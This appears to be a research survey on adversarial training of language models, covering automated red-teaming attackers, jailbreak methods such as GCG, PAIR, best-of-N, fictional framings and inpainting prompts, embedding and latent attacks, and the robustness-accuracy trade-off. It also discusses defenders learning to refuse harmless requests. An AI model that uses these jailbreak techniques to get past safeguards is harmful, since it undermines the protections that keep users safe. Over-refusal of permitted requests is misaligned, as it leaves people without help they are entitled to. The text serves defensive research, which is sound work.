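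In an example run with a 14-billion-parameter attacker, the attacker's rewards started high and the defender gradually caught up. Both models' rewards fluctuated until about step 500, while the defender stayed helpful on harmless requests. But runs lasted at most 500 steps, so there is little evidence about whether the rewards would have stayed level. Bullwinkel and colleagues stop training when attack success levels off, because they expect further training to overfit the defender to a narrow set of attacks.

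They then removed each part of the recipe and trained for 300 steps with three random seeds. The table gives the mean ASR and standard deviation:

| Version | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 22.9% ± 5.8 |
| Rewards in one weighted sum | 30.4% ± 14.9 | 27.3% ± 4.3 |
| Switching models every step | 22.9% ± 6.6 | 28.2% ± 5.9 |
| No pretrained attacker | 32.1% ± 16.9 | 29.4% ± 6.0 |

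With three seeds, the differences in the means are within the noise. Results on WildJailbreak varied more without a pretrained attacker or separate normalisation, which suggests that both make the outcome more predictable, but three runs can't establish this. Helpfulness stayed high in every version. No single part of the recipe therefore explains why these runs were stable and AdvGame's GRPO runs were not. The choice of judge is another possible explanation. Bullwinkel and colleagues used GPT-4.1 with a detailed scoring guide, while Paulus and colleagues used an open 32-billion-parameter model for their Qwen runs.

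Stable training also didn't produce a clearly safer model. With a seven-billion-parameter attacker, AdvGRPO lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak by 63% of its starting value. The unstable GRPO version of AdvGame lowered it by 68%.

### Diversity collapse

Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed that their attackers came to rely on a few ways of framing a request, mostly as fiction. They argue that the objective causes this, since it rewards any framing that works and doesn't reward trying others. As in RLHF, a small difference in reward can become a very large difference in odds. Suppose one framing succeeds 50% of the time and another 45%. With a weight β of 0.005 on the KL penalty, the optimal attacker's odds of choosing the better framing over the other would be $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times what they were at the start. Real training stops long before that point, but it moves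 in that direction.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the narrowing during co-training with that value of β. GRPO trained a Qwen attacker with 14 billion parameters, and DPO trained a smaller defender, Phi-4-mini. Each of the 12 rounds contained two attacker updates and one defender update. The attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 held-out requests, and an embedding model turned each attack into a list of numbers. Tava compared the spread of the attacks before and after training:

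$$\text{spread retained} = \frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{trained})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{untrained})}$$

Here $d_b$ is the average distance between the attacks on request b. A value of 1 means that the attacks are as varied as they were at the start. After 24 attacker updates, the three runs had these results, with success measured against the original defender:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
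| Spread retained | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Spread retained, attacks of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First-attempt success, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First-attempt success, after training | 85% | 58% | 77% |

The second row matters because the attacks grew longer during training, and longer attacks tend to lie closer together in the embedding. Length accounts for only part of the decline.

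The spread narrowed unevenly and after a delay. In two runs it first rose, to as much as 1.66 times its starting value, and fell below 0.75 only after ten to twelve updates. In one run it recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates before falling again. Someone running a short test could therefore have concluded that training increased variety.

Runs 1 and 3 also ended with different mixes of strategies, despite a similar loss of spread. At the end of Run 1, hypothetical or fictional framings made up 79% of successful attacks. At the end of Run 3, they made up 32%, and three other strategies made up between 17% and 30% each. Tava labeled the strategies automatically, by comparing each attack's embedding with short descriptions of them. Even so, the contrast suggests that a developer should count strategies as well as measure distances.

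All three runs used co-training, so they can't show whether it caused the narrowing. Tava also stopped after seeing the spread fall below the threshold of 0.75 in every run, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

Liu and colleagues made the comparison that Tava's experiment lacks, though with a different algorithm. They trained one attacker by self-play and another against a fixed defender. The self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse by a measure of meaning. GPT-4o sorted the attacks into 35 tactics. The attacker trained against the fixed defender used a single tactic 86.3% of the time, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. Only about 60% of its rewrites matched the seed request in being harmful or harmless.

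A learning defender may slow the attacker's loss of variety by reducing the reward for its favourite attack, which would explain these results. They are consistent with Tava's, because an attacker facing a learning defender can keep more variety than one facing a fixed defender and still lose some of what it started with. The training data may matter too. Liu and colleagues drew on 26,000 seeds, half of them harmless, while each of Tava's runs reused 96 harmful requests.

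### Varied words, the same strategy

Token entropy measures how uncertain a model is about its next token, and it usually falls during reinforcement learning. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways of keeping it up. An entropy bonus rewards the attacker for less predictable wording whenever its entropy drops below a limit. On-policy entropy-flow optimisation (OPEFO) rescales the updates so that those that raise entropy balance those that lower it. They tested both methods for 200 steps against a fixed GPT-4.1:

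| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| ASR | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Overlap in wording (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Difference in meaning (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus made the attacks slightly more varied but lowered their success rate by ten points. Raising its maximum strength from 0.1 to 0.15 made the entropy grow uncontrollably and the attacks incoherent. OPEFO avoided both problems but did not change the attacker's dominant strategy.

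Average entropy per token is a poor guide to how varied an attacker's strategies are. Choosing evenly among ten strategies adds log 10, or 2.3 units, of entropy to the whole attack. In a 300-token attack, that is less than 0.01 per token, while the measured average was about 1. An attacker could therefore abandon nine of its ten strategies with almost no change in the average. The entropy bonus applied only to the first five tokens, where an attacker commits to an approach. With the bonus, the attacker mainly varied its opening phrases and settings, and it still presented each request as part of a harmless fictional or professional scenario.

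### Rewarding variety directly

Other methods make variety part of the goal. Curiosity-driven red-teaming adds a reward for novelty. Rainbow Teaming uses quality-diversity search, which looks for good attacks of many kinds instead of the single best one. Beutel and colleagues (2024) give the attacker varied goals and reward attacks that differ from its earlier attempts. None of the four co-training methods includes such a reward, although Bullwinkel and colleagues propose adding one for strategies the attacker hasn't used recently.

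Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter attacker with GRPO against fixed models in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. Adding a diversity reward sometimes made attacks more varied and more successful on goals that were absent from training. But it also made training less stable, and some runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers.

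An attacker could also exploit a reward for distance between attacks. Tava found that even before training, short attacks were more spread out than long ones, so an attacker could earn some of this reward just by writing shorter attacks. A reward based on strategy labels would avoid that shortcut, but the attacker might then learn to mislead the labeller.

Varying the attacker's instructions may be a safer way to keep its attacks varied. Padmakumar and colleagues gave their attacker more than 36,000 different training prompts, many of which named a specific example of the goal and a way to disguise the request. They used no diversity reward, yet their best models' successful attacks were only slightly less varied than the untrained model's. Among the trained models, the more successful ones also tended to produce more varied attacks, so success and variety don't always conflict.

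Another option is to replay old attacks, which helps in simple games. The four co-training methods generate attacks with the current attacker or its moving average and don't keep a pool of earlier attacks. A pool would let the defender keep training against strategies the attacker has dropped, but it wouldn't add strategies the attacker never found.

### What a narrow attacker does to the defender

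A defender learns only from the attacks it is trained on. Training against a seven-billion-parameter attacker lowered the ASR of AdvGRPO's defender from 23.7% to 2.0% on WildGuardTest, another set of harmful prompts, but only from 39.3% to 25.7% on DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the result on DAN was weaker because their attacker produced a narrow range of attacks. Doubling the attacker's size lowered the ASR by another ten points on WildJailbreak but by less than two on DAN, so a stronger attacker didn't fix the weakness on DAN.

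Other results fit this explanation but don't prove it. MAGIC's attacker began with examples of 20 rewriting strategies, and its Qwen defender reached an ASR of 4.3% on DAN. AdvGame's Llama defender had an ASR of 42.0% on DAN, compared with 49.3% before training. Paulus and colleagues think their Llama attacker covered a smaller range of attacks than the Qwen one, though they say this to explain why the Llama defender refused so many harmless requests. A proper test would train the same defender against equally successful attackers that differ only in the variety of their attacks.

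A narrow attacker can also make training look as though it has settled. Wen and colleagues saved attackers and defenders at several stages and tested them against each other on 320 harmful requests. The attackers improved at first, the defenders adapted, and further progress then became harder for the attackers. They interpret this as an approach to equilibrium. But progress would also level off if the attacker had stopped exploring and the defender resisted only the few strategies the attacker still used. Training a new attacker from scratch against the finished defender would help distinguish equilibrium from a narrow attacker.

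## Does adversarial training of language models protect against unseen attacks?

Training a language model on one kind of attack usually makes it resist others too, but the protection weakens as attacks become less like those in training. In a 2026 test of three adversarially trained versions of Llama3-8B, an open model, four familiar attacks had success rates of 15% or less, but a newer class of natural-sounding prompts succeeded on 77% to 94% of requests. Adding prompts of that class to the training lowered their success rate to 32%, but nobody knows how well such a model would resist the next new class.

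### The injury classifier

At Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, Ziegler and colleagues tried to build a system that would continue stories without ever describing an injury to a character. A language model read three sentences and proposed a fourth, and a separate classifier estimated the probability that a character was injured in the new sentence. If the estimate was above about 0.2%, the system discarded the sentence and generated another. This threshold was so strict that the classifier rejected roughly a quarter of harmless sentences, but raters liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones.

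The researchers attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each. In the first, contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored as safe. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those passages to produce more. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The researchers removed one ordinary example for every attack they added, so any improvement had to come from the kind of data and not the amount.

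The retrained classifier took about twice as long to fool. The average time to find a failure rose from 20 to 44 minutes by hand and from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool. On 100,033 ordinary examples, the original and retrained classifiers each missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious ones. With so few failures at the start, the test was too small to reveal any improvement.

The longer search times may also overstate the gain. Contractors tended to write borderline cases, such as a passage that only implied an earlier death, so the training data contained few blatant injuries. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they still found direct injuries that the classifier missed. Redwood later judged that the project fell well short of its aim. It suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise features of these particular attacks, which would slow down the same attackers without making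 the classifier better at detecting injuries.

### Training against one optimised suffix

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) applied adversarial training to a chat model. Their method, R2D2, trains against GCG, which uses gradients to search for a string of tokens to append to a harmful request. GCG took 20 minutes to produce one attack on a seven-billion-parameter model, far too long to start from scratch at every update, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attacks. At each of 500 updates, it draws eight attacks from the pool, improves them with five more search steps against the current model, and trains on the results. Every 50 updates, it restarts a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

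The loss for an attacked request x is

$$-\log\big(1-p_\theta(t\,|\,x)\big) \;-\; \log p_\theta(r\,|\,x)$$

where t is the harmful text that the attack aims for and r is a fixed refusal. The expression with t pushes the model away from the harmful text, and the expression with r pulls it towards the refusal. A retain loss on ordinary conversations keeps the model useful.

Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to the recipe for Zephyr-7B. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the resulting model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. R2D2 improved resistance to every attack they tried, but it helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as the rewording attack PAIR. They concluded that broad robustness might require training on several different attacks.

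Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 had also learned, in part, to refuse a grammatical form, the command. Harmful requests in the standard training sets are mostly commands, with openings such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". The R2D2 model refused to tell a story when given a command, but agreed when the request began with "Could you please". The same polite opening got it to answer a harmful request that it had refused as a command. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed this behavior in their own models too.

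### Attacks on embeddings and activations

GCG is slow because text is discrete. An attacker can swap one token for another but can't move a little way between them, so the search has to try many candidates. Gradient steps can shift embeddings directly, as they shift pixels. Xhonneux and colleagues needed 20 passes through the model to compute one such attack, while R2D2 needed 2,570. Their continuous adversarial training (CAT) minimises

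$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y^-\,|\,E(x)+\delta^*) - \log p_\theta(y^+\,|\,E(x)+\delta^*)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{u}\big[\log p_\theta(y\,|\,x)\big]$$

Here E(x) is the sequence of embeddings for a harmful request, y⁻ is a harmful answer and y⁺ a refusal. The last expectation is a retain loss over ordinary conversations. The attack shifts each token's embedding by at most ε to make the harmful answer as likely as possible:

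$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} \; \log p_\theta(y^-\,|\,E(x)+\delta)$$

CAT and R2D2 also use different losses to push the model away from the harmful answer. R2D2's push fades as the answer becomes unlikely, while CAT's never fades by itself. At a probability of 0.001, R2D2's push is about a thousandth as strong as CAT's. Xhonneux and colleagues add cut-offs to CAT's loss to prevent over-optimisation. When they tried R2D2's loss instead, they couldn't find a model that was both robust and reasonably useful.

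The training attacks contained no adversarial text, yet training on them made GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR less successful against the Gemma and Zephyr models. PAIR still succeeded often against Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. The attacks were necessary, because Gemma did not become more robust when it was fine-tuned without them using CAPO, the preference version of the method.

Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between models' losses under embedding attacks and under GCG. The reported p-value of 0.0075 is what the standard test gives for a correlation of that size across four models. The relationship may be real, but four models are too few to establish that embedding attacks are a reliable substitute for text attacks in general.

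Latent adversarial training moves the attack further into the network. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues use a similar pair of goals, away from harmful answers and towards safe ones, but perturb activations. In simplified form, the attack becomes

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \; \log p_\theta\big(y^-\,|\,h_\ell(x)+\delta\big)$$

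where $h_\ell(x)$ stands for the activations at layer ℓ. The attack is targeted, meaning that it steers the model towards a particular harmful answer. An earlier version by Casper and colleagues was untargeted and only made the desired answer less likely.

Perturbing activations resembles Christiano's proposal to relax the adversary's task, because the search can reach a dangerous internal state without finding a text that produces it. But there may be no such text, so training can end up defending against attacks that no text could carry out while missing real ones. Embedding attacks have the same problem.

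### Combining rewordings with embedding attacks

Small shifts around a request stay close to its original wording. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, therefore reword some of the harmful requests first, using a set of predefined strategies, and then perturb the embeddings of the reworded versions. If R(x) is the set of rewordings of x, the attacker may choose any point in

$$\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in R(x),\; \|\delta\|\le\epsilon\,\}$$

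They compared methods on Zephyr-7B and counted how many requests at least one attack could break. This "any attack" rate matters because an attacker needs only one method that works. It includes several attacks that the table leaves out:

| Training | Rewordings | PAIR | GCG | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% |
| R2D2 | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 77.5% |
| CAT | 40.0% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 70.0% |
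| Latent, with a KL retain loss | 62.5% | 85.0% | 45.0% | 97.5% |
| Rewordings only | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% |
| Rewordings and embedding attacks in separate batches | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 22.5% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% |

Training on rewordings alone left the model vulnerable to GCG, while training on embedding attacks alone left it vulnerable to rewordings. Using both in separate batches removed most of the weakness. Applying the embedding attacks on top of the rewordings lowered the "any attack" rate by another 7.5 points. Judging by the spacing of the percentages, the test probably used 40 requests, so this is a difference of only three requests.

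The test used the same type of rewordings as MixAT's training, and PAIR also rewords requests. GCG, the attack in the table least like anything MixAT trained on, had the highest success rate against the MixAT model. A variant that also trained on GCG attacks cut GCG's success rate to 2.5% and the "any attack" rate to 7.5%.

An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on how researchers run it. Against CAT on Zephyr, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time in Xhonneux and colleagues' test and 42.5% in this one. Against R2D2, it succeeded 40% of the time in their test and 7.5% in this one.

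### Why embedding attacks can protect against text attacks

CAT trains on embedding shifts much smaller than those caused by replacing a token. Xhonneux and colleagues allowed shifts of 5% to 10% of an average embedding's length, whereas two embeddings of equal length pointing in unrelated directions are about 1.4 times their length apart. So CAT's protection against text attacks can't be explained by treating them as a special case of the embedding attacks it trains on, even though a model that resisted every shift as large as a token replacement would also resist the replacement.

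Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, derived a bound in which protection grows gradually with the size of the shifts. They studied a linear transformer, a one-layer simplification of a language model, on a toy task. Each prompt contains N solved examples of a hidden linear rule, followed by a new input whose output the model must predict. During training, the attacker shifts the embeddings of the examples by up to ε. At test time, the attacker shifts the last M inputs themselves by up to ρ, which stands in for an adversarial suffix. Fu and Wang proved that the error under this attack is at most of the order of

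$$\frac{\big(1+M\rho^2/N^2\big)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4} \;+\; \text{constant}$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. If they all equal 1, training with ε = 1 halves the fraction compared with training without an attack, and training with ε = 2 divides it by 17. Robustness to shifted embeddings therefore carries over to shifted inputs in this model, at least in the sense that the limit on the error falls.

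The constant doesn't show how much ability the model can lose as it becomes more robust. In Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model, if the embedding matrix stays fixed, the predictions shrink towards zero as ε grows. With a very large ε, the model ignores its examples entirely, so altering them can't mislead it, but it can't do the task either, like a chatbot that refuses every request.

Evidence from real models fits this account but doesn't test it closely. Xhonneux and colleagues found that Gemma models trained with a larger ε resisted GCG better but lost more of their general ability. Fu and Wang tested another implication of the bound, that very large and very small singular values both hurt robustness. When they added a penalty on the spread of the singular values to CAT, GCG's success rate fell on four of six models. However, they also cut the weight on the safety part of the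 loss from 0.5 to 0.1, so the penalty may not be the cause. Varying the penalty's strength fivefold had no consistent effect.

### Short suffixes in training, long ones in attacks

In a similar toy setting, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, asked how robustness depends on the length of the attack. Longer suffixes make stronger attacks, but they also take longer to compute during training. If training perturbs $M_{\text{train}}$ examples and the attacker later perturbs $M_{\text{test}}$, the part of their error bound that depends on the attack is of the order of

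$$N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4} \;=\; N^2\left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^{4}$$

Doubling the suffix length used in training therefore keeps the bound the same against an attack suffix four times as long. The result assumes that the suffix isn't much longer than the original prompt and that the attacker's shifts are fairly large.

Fu and colleagues then trained five open models of seven or eight billion parameters against GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. Training on 20 tokens lowered GCG's success rate by at least 30% in every case. Across the combinations of lengths, the success rate correlated with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ at above 0.7 for every model. This is better evidence that the success rate rises with attack length and falls with training length than it is for the square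 root, since many other formulas with the same pattern would also correlate with the success rate.

The relationship was less reliable for other methods of finding suffixes. On Llama-3-8B, for example, it disappeared for GCQ, although training still kept that attack's success rate at or below 50%. Results were mixed for attacks that don't use suffixes. On Vicuna-7B, training on 20-token suffixes cut the success rate of DeepInception, a fictional-scenario attack, from 76% to zero. It cut PAIR's from 84% to 42%, but training on 50-token suffixes cut it only to 55%. Training on short suffixes therefore protects well against longer suffixes from the same search, but protection against other kinds of attack varies and doesn't steadily improve with longer training suffixes.

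### Missing prompts as well as missing perturbations

Hu and colleagues offer a general explanation for these uneven results. Ideally, training would minimise the average worst-case loss over all the prompts and harmful answers that occur in natural language. Actual training can fall short because the search fails to find the worst perturbation around a prompt, or because the training set covers natural language so badly that many natural prompts are far from any training example. Hu and colleagues argue that earlier work concentrated on the search and neglected coverage. Reweighting, as in the WARDEN method of Zhang and colleagues, doesn't add coverage either.

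To widen the coverage, Hu and colleagues used a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model predicts text from left to right, so it can easily produce an answer to a given prompt but not a prompt for a given answer. A diffusion model can fill in missing text anywhere. Their distributional adversarial training (DAT) has four steps:

1. Take a harmful answer from the HarmBench training set.
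2. Have the diffusion model fill in 1,000 prompts that could plausibly precede it.
3. Try the prompts on the model to be defended, and keep the 16 that work best.
4. Run continuous adversarial training on these prompts, with a retain loss that keeps the model's outputs on ordinary prompts close to what they were.

Prompts made this way also work as attacks, a method Hu and colleagues call inpainting. Inpainting prompts made for Llama3-8B transferred much better than GCG's strings did to five other models, some of them already hardened against attack. This suggests that inpainting exploits patterns in language that many models share, rather than the quirks of one model that GCG exploits.

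The main test used 100 harmful requests from another set, JailbreakBench. Besides GCG and PAIR, it included best-of-N, which tries 1,000 randomly scrambled versions of a request, and direct repetition, which asks the plain request 1,000 times. An attack counted as successful if any of its attempts worked. The results on Llama3-8B were:

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct repetition | Inpainting | Any attack |
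|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |

The circuit-breaker defence trains the model to redirect the internal representations associated with harmful output, rather than searching for attacks. It stopped GCG and PAIR about as well as adversarial training did, but not best-of-N or inpainting.

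Each figure counts the best of many attempts, so the 88% means that CAT left most requests open to somebody willing to try many wordings, not that a single natural-sounding prompt gets through 88% of the time. DAT improved on this without refusing more harmless requests than CAT. On Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model, DAT lowered the "any attack" rate to 18%, compared with 93% for CAT and 75% for MixAT.

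DAT, however, trained on prompts from the same diffusion procedure that produced the inpainting attack, although for different harmful requests. Inpainting was therefore an unseen attack only for CAT, latent training and MixAT. On the other four attacks, which were absent from its training, DAT did about as well as CAT and no better than MixAT. On Llama3-8B, DAT's large advantage on the "any attack" measure comes entirely from inpainting.

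The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the older methods than for DAT's resistance to unseen attacks. An "any attack" rate also depends heavily on which attacks are included. Dékány and colleagues measured 40% for a published Llama3-8B model with latent training. Hu and colleagues measured 94% for a published model of this kind, using different requests and an additional class of attack.

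### How many prompts, and which ones

Hu and colleagues also trained Llama3-8B on the diffusion prompts without perturbing the embeddings. Inpainting then succeeded only 23% of the time, but best-of-N succeeded 88% of the time and GCG 20%. The model therefore needed both kinds of training, because training on diffusion prompts alone left it open to scrambled text and optimised strings, while training on embedding attacks alone had left it open to natural prompts.

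They then varied the number and quality of the prompts. From the 1,000 prompts generated for each harmful behaviour, they selected either those most likely to draw out the harmful answer or those least likely to. These runs used different settings from the main test, so the figure for 16 strong prompts differs from the 32% there:

| Prompts for each behaviour | Inpainting success |
|---|---|
| 1 strong prompt | 54% |
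| 16 strong prompts | 22% |
| 16 weak prompts | 61% |

Adding strong prompts helped, and a single strong prompt helped more than 16 weak ones, so the gains depend on more than the amount of data. Hu and colleagues conclude that the prompts have to come from the region of natural language where harmful answers are likely.

Attack strength is a simpler explanation that fits the comparison equally well. The filter kept the prompts that worked best on the model being defended, so the two sets differed in strength but may not have differed in how natural they were. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare natural and unnatural prompts that succeed equally often.

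Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error from using the diffusion model in place of natural language. If every loss lies between −B and B, the two versions of the average worst-case loss differ by at most 2Bε, where ε is the average distance between the diffusion model's prompts and natural ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Since the two averages can never differ by more than 2B, the bound is informative only if ε is well below 1, and the paper doesn't measure ε. The bound also applies to all the prompts the diffusion model would produce, whereas DAT trains on the most effective 16 in a thousand.

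### Are new jailbreaks really new?

Some attacks that get past refusal training need no search, such as rewording a request in the past tense (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024). Hu and colleagues cite past-tense and translated requests as signs of poor coverage, but they didn't test DAT on either, so it is unclear whether prompts from a diffusion model cover such cases.

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (ICLR 2026) offers a more optimistic view. It proposes that new jailbreaks mostly recombine the "skills" used in older ones, meaning general techniques such as setting a request inside a story or splitting it into harmless-looking parts. If the number of skills is limited, a developer could prepare a model for future attacks by training it on many combinations of known skills, without predicting the attacks themselves.

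To test this, the researchers used language models to extract skills from 32 papers on attacks, published over two years, and compressed these skills into a smaller dictionary. Combinations of a few earlier skills explained held-out attacks well, and the explanations improved as the dictionary grew. Models trained on combinations of skills also resisted unseen attacks better, including some that take several turns of conversation.

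Describing an attack in terms of old skills is easier than defending against it, so the training result is more informative than the dictionary. Both are consistent with MixAT and DAT, where widening the range of attacks helped more than searching harder around the same requests. But the dictionary contains only published techniques that a language model can put into words. A string found by GCG works through details of one model's weights, and a verbal description of the technique is little help in predicting which string will work. An attacker who studies the trained model can also look for the combinations that its training covered least.

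## What does worst-case training cost in helpfulness, capability and compute?

Adversarially trained language models usually keep their general knowledge but often refuse more harmless requests. When Hu and colleagues applied continuous adversarial training to Llama3-8B, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, went from 63.8% to 63.7%, but the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests it answered fell from 66.0% to 46.4%. Other methods have caused much smaller drops. Much of the compute goes into the inner maximisation, which needs far less of it on embeddings or activations than on text.

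### Why accuracy and robustness can conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple task on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak ones. Each weak feature has mean η in one class and −η in the other, with noise of standard deviation 1. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the noise in their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that uses the average is right more than 99% of the time.

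An attacker who may shift every feature by 0.06 can move the weak features' average from 0.03 to −0.03, or the reverse. They then look exactly like the weak features of the wrong class. In 95% of attacked inputs, the strong feature still points to the right class while the weak ones point to the wrong one. The same combination occurs in the 5% of the other class's unaltered inputs whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered data can get at most a fifth of that 5% wrong, so it can get at most a fifth of the 95% right under attack, or 19%. In general,

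$$\text{accuracy under attack} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

where p is the reliability of the strong feature and δ is the error rate on unaltered data. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without an attack.

More data wouldn't help, because the limit applies even to a classifier that knows the whole distribution. In the toy model of Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, by contrast, the attacker could shift each feature by only half its average. The features therefore stayed informative, and a few more examples restored robustness.

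### TRADES makes the trade adjustable

A classifier's errors under attack include the inputs it gets wrong anyway and those it gets right but that lie close enough to a class boundary for the attacker to push them across. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, gave each kind its own term in a method called TRADES:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

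The first term rewards correct outputs $f_\theta(x)$ on unaltered images. The second penalises any change in the output when the attacker alters the image, whether or not the original output was correct. Raising 1/λ gives more weight to stability. On CIFAR-10, this had the following effect:

| 1/λ | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
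| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The first gains in robustness came with relatively little loss of accuracy. Raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under attack by 18 points and reduced accuracy on unaltered images by about 4 points, while raising it from 1 to 5 added 6 points under attack and lost 5 on unaltered images. On handwritten digits, accuracy on unaltered images fell by only a quarter of a point over the whole range, probably because the task is easier.

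Zhang and colleagues also describe an extreme case. Suppose the inputs lie on a line and the correct label switches after every stretch of length ε. A perfect classifier makes no errors on unaltered inputs, but an attacker who can move an input by ε can always push it into the next stretch and cause an error. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong half the time, with or without an attack, and no classifier does better under attack. The closest equivalent among language models is one that refuses every request.

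### Does the conflict come from the data or the training?

The classes in real image collections may be far enough apart to avoid the conflict between accuracy and robustness. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that any two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about seven times the usual ε of 0.031. If classes are at least 2r apart, an image shifted by less than r is still closest to its own class. A classifier that picks the class containing the nearest possible image would therefore be both accurate and robust.

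Building such a classifier would require knowing every image that belongs to each class, so its existence doesn't show that a network can learn it from 50,000 examples. Yang and colleagues blame the training methods, which produced much higher accuracy on training images than on new ones. Adding dropout to TRADES narrowed this gap and improved test accuracy both with and without attacks. Tsipras and colleagues had already argued that even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks may get some of their accuracy from features that an attacker can manipulate, and that robust training stops them from using those features.

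*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed that extra training examples can increase a model's error on new data even when their labels are correct. Suppose the true rule is $y = x_1$, and a linear model with three weights has seen only the input (0, 0, 1), whose answer is 0. The smallest weights that fit are all zero. Adding the input (1, 1, 0), whose answer is 1, changes the smallest fitting weights to (½, ½, 0). If $x_1$ and $x_2$ vary independently around zero in new data, with variances of 1 and 9, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 2.5. Enough additional examples would determine all the weights and remove the problem.

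On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the accuracy gap between ordinary and adversarial training narrowed as they added labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues found the opposite trend, most clearly on handwritten digits, where adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when data were scarce and reduced it when data were plentiful. The effect of more data seems to depend on the task.

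Raghunathan and colleagues recommend robust self-training, which adds unlabelled examples to the training data and keeps the robust model's predictions on them close to those of an ordinarily trained model. They proved that this eliminates the loss of accuracy in linear regression without noise. On CIFAR-10, it led to fewer errors than plain adversarial training on both unaltered and attacked images, for every amount of labelled data they tried. A shortage of data therefore explains at least part of the loss of accuracy on images.

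### Why a model can learn to refuse everything

The adversarial term of the loss in continuous adversarial training is the log-probability of a harmful answer minus the log-probability of a refusal. A model that refuses every prompt minimizes this term, and no attack can raise it. The term also doesn't increase when the model refuses a harmless request, such as one for a soup recipe.

A retain loss supplies the missing penalty. Hu and colleagues use

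$$L_{\mathrm{adv}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

where x is an ordinary prompt and $p_{\theta_0}$ is the model before adversarial training. As in robust self-training, an earlier model's outputs on ordinary inputs serve as the target. This also preserves any unnecessary refusals that the earlier model gave. And the retain loss directly protects only the kinds of prompt it includes. Hu and colleagues used general conversations, which probably contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the model could learn to refuse those at little cost.

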